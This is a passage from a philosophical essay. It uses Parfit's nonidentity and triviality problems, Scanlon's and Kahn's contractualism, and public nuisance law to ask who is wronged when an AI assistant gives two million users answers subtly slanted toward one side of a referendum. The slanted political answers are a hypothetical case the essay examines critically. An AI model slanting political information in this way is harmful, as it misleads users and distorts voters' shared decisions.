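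The same problem arises for public policy. Parfit imagines a cheap energy policy that increases global warming and kills many people centuries later. The choice of policy also affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, so the people it kills would never have been born under the alternative. Transport can also affect who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit asking how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. If the rail lines are a waste of money, people born decades later may live in a poorer region, but many of them will owe their existence to the lines. The problem doesn't arise for today's taxpayers, because they exist whichever way the vote goes.

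One solution is to judge outcomes impersonally, without asking whom they are good or bad for. Clare's choice is then worse simply because it leads to a shorter life. The best-known theory of this kind, total utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by how much well-being they contain. But this leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, as long as its total well-being was higher. Some philosophers reply that this conclusion isn't repugnant, or that almost every credible theory implies something similar.

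Parfit later thought his early appeal to impersonal principles was a serious mistake. He proposed instead that an outcome can be less good for people without being worse for anyone. Clare's child benefits from existing, but the other child would have benefited more. This explanation still refers to what people gain and lose, so it may appeal to those who dislike impersonal theories.

He also argued that the narrow approach can't rank outcomes consistently. Consider three possible outcomes, each of which leaves out one of three people:

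| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 | Never exists |
| B | Lives to 80 | Never exists | Lives to 60 |
| C | Never exists | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 |

Suppose we count only effects on people who exist in both of the outcomes we are comparing. Then A is worse than B because it is worse for Tom, B is worse than C because it is worse for Harry, and C is worse than A because it is worse for Dick. But three outcomes can't each be worse than the next in a circle. Each outcome contains one life of 60 years and one of 80, so they are surely equally good.

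The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other responses. Some philosophers accept that choices like Clare's aren't wrong, some argue that an act can harm or wrong a child without making the child worse off, and some look to the parent's motives. A company that infers its innocence from the lack of a victim relies on a principle that also excuses Clare, though her case doesn't prove that a slant is wrong.

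### The Triviality Problem

A different defence is that the slant did affect people, but each effect was too trivial to matter. Parfit called this the Triviality Problem in the same talk. Many people believe that it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give each of many people an extra minute. Parfit imagines a million people who can each help another million people in either of these ways. If each helper gives a year to a different person, everyone in the second group gains a year. If each helper instead gives everyone a minute, everyone gains a million minutes, or almost two years, so the supposedly trivial benefits are better for everyone.

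Small harms add up in the same way. In another of his examples, each of a million people can avoid an hour of pain by causing each of the same million other people a millionth of a day of pain, less than a tenth of a second. If they all do so, each of the others suffers for a whole day.

Many acts can be bad together without each one being bad. One glass of wine may be harmless even though twenty would be dangerous, because the harm of each glass depends on how many others the drinker has had. In Parfit's example, however, each extra minute is worth the same no matter how many others there are.

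The referendum example resembles these cases more than it seems to. The risks to the retired homeowner add up because all two million answers make the same tax more likely, even though the nudges don't add up in any one user's life. In an even race, one answer has about a 2 in 100 million chance of changing the result, so its expected cost to her is less than a thousandth of a cent a year. Together, the two million answers give her a 4% chance of losing $400 a year, an expected cost of $16 a year. That is a small sum but no longer a trivial one, and other homeowners face the same risk.

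### When each act harms someone but the policy doesn't

Most cases in this debate involve acts that seem harmless one at a time but do harm together. *The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin 2022) describes the reverse. An officer orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. Many years later, each mine seriously injures a child. If the soldiers lay 1,000 mines or more, local families leave the area, and this changes which children are later born.

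If one soldier had refused, one child would have escaped injury. That child would still have been born, because the other 1,999 mines would still have driven the families away. So each soldier makes a child worse off. But if the officer had given no order, other children would have been born instead of these. The order as a whole therefore makes none of the injured children worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. An injured child apparently has a complaint against the soldier but not against the officer who gave the order.

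Tomlin also imagines that the officer can release all the mines by pressing a button. The children wouldn't exist without this single act, so it makes nobody worse off. It would be strange if this gave the officer a reason to press the button instead of giving the order, especially if the button injured one more child. Tomlin thinks such cases support Parfit's view that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect leaves an existing person worse off or brings a worse-off person into existence. Some philosophers he discussed the cases with were unpersuaded.

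An assistant's answers to questions about the rail lines don't have this structure, but they raise the same question of whom to complain to. Tomlin suggests treating acts as a group if a policy-maker has authority over them and intends them, and also if they can be justified only together. The company has great control over its model's answers, which is a reason to judge them together even if it didn't intend the slant. But each answer informs its user whether or not the assistant answers anyone else, which is a reason to judge them separately. This reason is weak for the slant, because an answer can inform its user without leaning towards Yes.

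Sometimes neither the acts nor the policy makes anyone worse off. In another of Tomlin's examples, a country's emissions kill off the plant that provides most of its income, and also cause a migration that changes who is born. No single emission changes either result. The next generation can't complain about any one emitter, and can't complain about all the emissions together because it wouldn't exist without them. Parfit's set-of-acts principle doesn't apply here, because it covers only people who together harm someone.

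### Complaints under contractualism

Contractualist theories hold that morality consists of principles that people can justify to one another, so who can complain, and about what, is central to these theories. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. That person's reason must be personal, based on how living under the principle would affect them, and they must consider how the alternatives would affect other people. So if an act is wrong, somebody has an objection to it.

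Scanlon's best-known example shows why it can be attractive to compare individual losses instead of adding them up. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and the only way to spare him an hour of severe pain is to interrupt the broadcast of a football match that a vast number of people are watching. No viewer would lose nearly as much from the interruption as Jones would suffer without it, and nobody experiences the viewers' total enjoyment, even though that total could outweigh his pain.

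The same reasoning makes a slant harder to criticize. If two million users each have a tiny complaint about the slant, but one engineer would lose her job if it were corrected, her complaint is much greater than any of theirs. If we may compare only one person's complaint with another's, the number of users makes no difference.

In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit wanted to drop this restriction to single people's complaints. He imagines that Jack and a million other people will all die at 30. Doctors can give either 40 more years to Jack or five more years to everyone, including Jack. Nobody else has as much at stake as Jack, so the restriction implies that he should get the 40 years. Parfit found this clearly false. He suggested that each of the others should be able to object "speaking on behalf of this group", because together they would gain far more than Jack would.

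In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) admits that he was wrong to compare complaints only in pairs. He now thinks that anyone who wants to reject a principle has to consider the reasons of everyone its rejection would affect. Suppose a rescuer can save either four people on one rock or three on another, and saves the three. The three survivors' claims balance those of three of the people left behind, which leaves the fourth person's claim unanswered. Any of the four could be that fourth person, so Scanlon concludes that the rescuer wrongs each of them.

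He hasn't accepted everything Parfit wanted. On his view, many people's small reasons can together count against someone else's objection, but they can't together form an objection, because no single person has them all. Two million people's small grievances about a slant in AI answers would therefore never amount to a large one, though small conveniences to as many people might count in the slant's favour.

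In practice, this may matter less than it seems. A balanced answer is just as convenient, so users lose nothing if the company corrects the slant. A small personal reason can be enough to reject a principle if little counts in the principle's favor. The engineer's case is harder, but most corrections, such as varying which side comes first, are unlikely to lead to anyone losing a job.

Scanlon also asks people to judge principles rather than single acts, partly because, as Parfit pointed out about pollution, small losses add up for each victim when many people act the same way. A single act may seem not to matter if it takes less than ten cents, or less than a minute of life, from each of many people. The retired homeowner can therefore object to a principle that lets companies ignore the slant in their assistants' answers, even though she could hardly object to one answer.

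People also have reason to want assurance. Most of us want to be confident that nobody is reading our messages, and it isn't enough that nobody is doing so today. A voter might similarly want to know that the assistant she relies on doesn't favor one side. This gives her a complaint about an unchecked slant even if it never changed her vote.

Scanlon thinks that most acts with trivial effects are wrong only because they break a norm that people need and generally follow. If there is no such norm yet, everyone should do something to help establish one, and quietly behaving well isn't enough. On this view, a company that secretly corrects its assistant's slant should also say publicly that assistants need a standard and that it is willing to meet one.

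### Harm that nobody is responsible for

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, takes a contractualist approach to harms that many people produce without coordinating. She calls a harm essentially aggregative if the outcome is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm attributable to each act. Gentrification is one of her examples. No affluent newcomer prices poorer residents out of a neighbourhood alone, and moving somewhere affordable does not seem wrong, but the residents still suffer.

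When many imperceptible contributions add up to a harm, we can't find anyone responsible for the whole outcome, and it is unclear who ought to act differently in future. Kahn regards it as a serious fault in a moral theory to leave both questions unanswered, because people are then exposed to harm that others could foresee and avoid.

Her definition excludes people who make decisions jointly, so it probably doesn't cover two million answers from one company's model. The company has a way to decide how its assistant answers, and we can hold it responsible. The definition fits better if several companies' assistants lean the same way by accident.

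Kahn looks for duties that nobody could reasonably reject, and assumes that some people will ignore whatever duties there are. A ban on everything that sometimes contributes to collective harms would be too strict, because it would forbid affluent people from ever moving to a working-class area. By the same logic, it might forbid AI assistants from discussing politics.

Parfit's principle can give duties to too few people, because it applies only to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. Kahn imagines three chemicals that are harmless separately but react in a lake to form a gas that kills six people. Twenty people release the first chemical, thirty the second and forty the third. Under Parfit's principle, only the first twenty have to stop. If even one of them refuses, the six people still die, and it seems unfair that the other seventy have no duty. Kahn prefers a principle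 based on Nefsky's work, under which all ninety should hold back while the deaths are still avoidable.

The same reasoning applies to the five companies in the earlier example, where any two could have changed the result by removing their slants. A rule that all five should remove their slants would still work if three refused.

Kahn thinks such restraint is only a temporary solution. In the long run, she thinks people should organise so that some authority prevents the harm. Governments are usually best placed to do this, in her view, because they can coordinate people, share the burdens fairly and enforce the rules. The people these rules protect don't need to know which of them would otherwise have suffered.

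### Who might hold a claim?

A slant can wrong only people who have a claim to an unslanted assistant. Users are the most likely to have such a claim, especially if the company has told them that its assistant is balanced. Scanlon thinks that people who invite others to rely on an assurance normally have to keep it. A user who relied on the company's assurance has a complaint if the assistant is slanted, whether or not her vote changed, just as Ben has a complaint about Ana's broken promise even if it did him no harm.

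Voters on the losing side may have lost more, but they weren't entitled to win. Votes depend on many things that have little to do with a measure's merits, such as how catchy the slogans are. At most, they can claim that the contest should have been fair, and voters on the winning side can claim this too. A supporter of the rail lines, for example, might object that the slant tainted a victory she would rather have won fairly.

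It is less clear that the company owes anything to people who have never dealt with it. Readers of AI-edited posts can at least argue that they never agreed to the edits. A voter who never used the assistant can point out that the election result binds her as much as anyone else, and that she could not have protected herself from the slant by checking other sources.

The last candidate for the wronged party is the electorate itself, which might have a claim to form its own judgement. Scanlon doubts that the aggregate of all persons has a good. But an electorate is more organised than a collection of people, because it makes decisions under agreed rules and those decisions bind its members. A university can own a building that none of its professors owns, so it isn't absurd that an electorate could hold a claim that no voter holds. Still, an electorate expresses its judgement mainly by voting,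 and the vote is what is in dispute here.

It may be simpler to say that each voter has the claim. In the example where voters became more accurate but their majority became less accurate, everyone was more likely to have to live with the wrong decision, so the group's loss was also a loss to its members. A loss to the group alone would have to leave the result, and everything else that matters to individual voters, unchanged. People might naturally regret that the electorate knew less in such a case, but it would be harder to explain who had been wronged.

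### Public nuisance

The law has long dealt with acts that affect everyone a little. If someone dumps rubble on a public road, thousands of drivers may have to take a detour. The dumping is a public nuisance. *On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg, 2024) explains a public nuisance as a breach of a basic civic obligation, where the breach makes public spaces or resources unavailable or unsafe for ordinary use. The state can go to court to have the rubble removed without showing that any particular driver lost anything.

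A private person usually can't sue over the detour. As *Public nuisance and particular damage in the modern law* (2018) explains, the claimant must have suffered damage beyond what the general public suffered. A driver who crashed into the rubble might qualify. Otherwise the proper claimant is the Attorney General, who represents the public. The traditional reason for this rule is that if everyone could sue, a wrongdoer might be punished a hundred times for the same act.

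In *Standing is a Nuisance*, Abdulla (2026) adds that courts wanted to prevent frivolous claims, improper motives and political litigation. He considers most of these reasons obsolete, partly because many claimants can now sue together in a class action, but thinks the worry about political litigation still applies to some cases. Mullenix reports that some American courts still applied the rule to public nuisance suits over COVID-19, rejecting them because the plaintiffs couldn't show a special injury.

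The remedy depends on whose right was violated. Goldberg explains that an order to remove the nuisance, or to pay for its removal, vindicates the public's right, while compensation vindicates a private one. A similar rule for assistants would let a public authority require a company to correct a slant without identifying the 10,000 voters. A user who wanted damages would have to show that the slant injured her in particular. Even the retired homeowner might fail this test, because every other homeowner has to pay the tax too.

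A related distinction, between private and public rights, affects who can sue in American federal courts. *History, Public Rights, and Article III Standing* (Smitherman, 2024) describes Justice Clarence Thomas's proposal that people suing over violations of their private rights shouldn't have to show any concrete injury, while people suing over public rights should have to show special damage. A user with a contract for balanced answers would fit the private category, since she could show that the contract was broken without proving that the breach had changed her vote.

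But it would be a stretch to treat a slanted answer as a public nuisance in law. Goldberg ties nuisance to physical spaces and resources, and public debate is neither. He also notes that US state high courts have mostly been sceptical of recent attempts to apply nuisance law to products such as guns and lead paint, although greater success in some lower courts has helped produce settlements worth billions of dollars. New Zealand's Supreme Court has been more open, allowing a man to take energy companies to trial over their contributions to climate change, which he said was harming coastal land that he and other members of his tribe use.

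At least one state has already called an AI company a public nuisance. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Those accusations don't concern slanted answers about politics.

Relying on a public official to sue is also riskier for votes than for roads, because many officials have a stake in a referendum, while hardly any benefit from rubble on a road. An attorney general who supported No might sue over a slant towards Yes but ignore one towards No. This old worry about political litigation is a good reason to give the job to an independent election regulator, or to require the authority to test for slants both ways.

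### Complaint, forgiveness and compensation

Some people may feel that a wrong without a wronged person is hardly a wrong. If Ana breaks a promise to Ben, he can demand an explanation, accept her apology, forgive her or ask her to make up for what he lost. If nobody has been wronged as Ben has, it seems that nobody can respond in these ways, and criticism of the company may look like mere disapproval.

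This objection is most convincing when applied to forgiveness. A regulator can close a case or decide not to impose a fine, but it can't forgive the company on behalf of the voters whose minds the slant changed. Those voters can't easily forgive the company either, because they don't know that the slant changed their minds. At most, a user could forgive the company in case it had changed hers.

Compensation is also difficult. If a court required each user to prove that the slant had probably changed their vote, it would reject every claim, since each user who voted Yes has only about a 1% chance of being among the 10,000 whose votes changed. Judges could instead divide a payment among all of these users, much as some American courts have divided liability among drug manufacturers by market share. But most of the money would go to people who had lost nothing, and a changed vote is hard to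 price. It would make more sense for the company to pay for independent tests of its assistant, or for balanced information before the next vote.

None of these problems prevents others from holding the company to account. A drunk driver who gets home safely has nobody to compensate, but the police can still stop him and his neighbours can still ask him to explain himself. To require a company to correct a slant, a regulator needs evidence that the answers are slanted and that the company could have prevented it, but it doesn't need to identify the victims.

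A duty can be stricter when no particular person is wronged. Ben can release Ana from her promise because she made it to him. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant for a one-sided case for the rail lines has no grounds to complain when she gets one. But if the company owes a duty to the public as a whole, she can't waive it on behalf of the other ten million voters.
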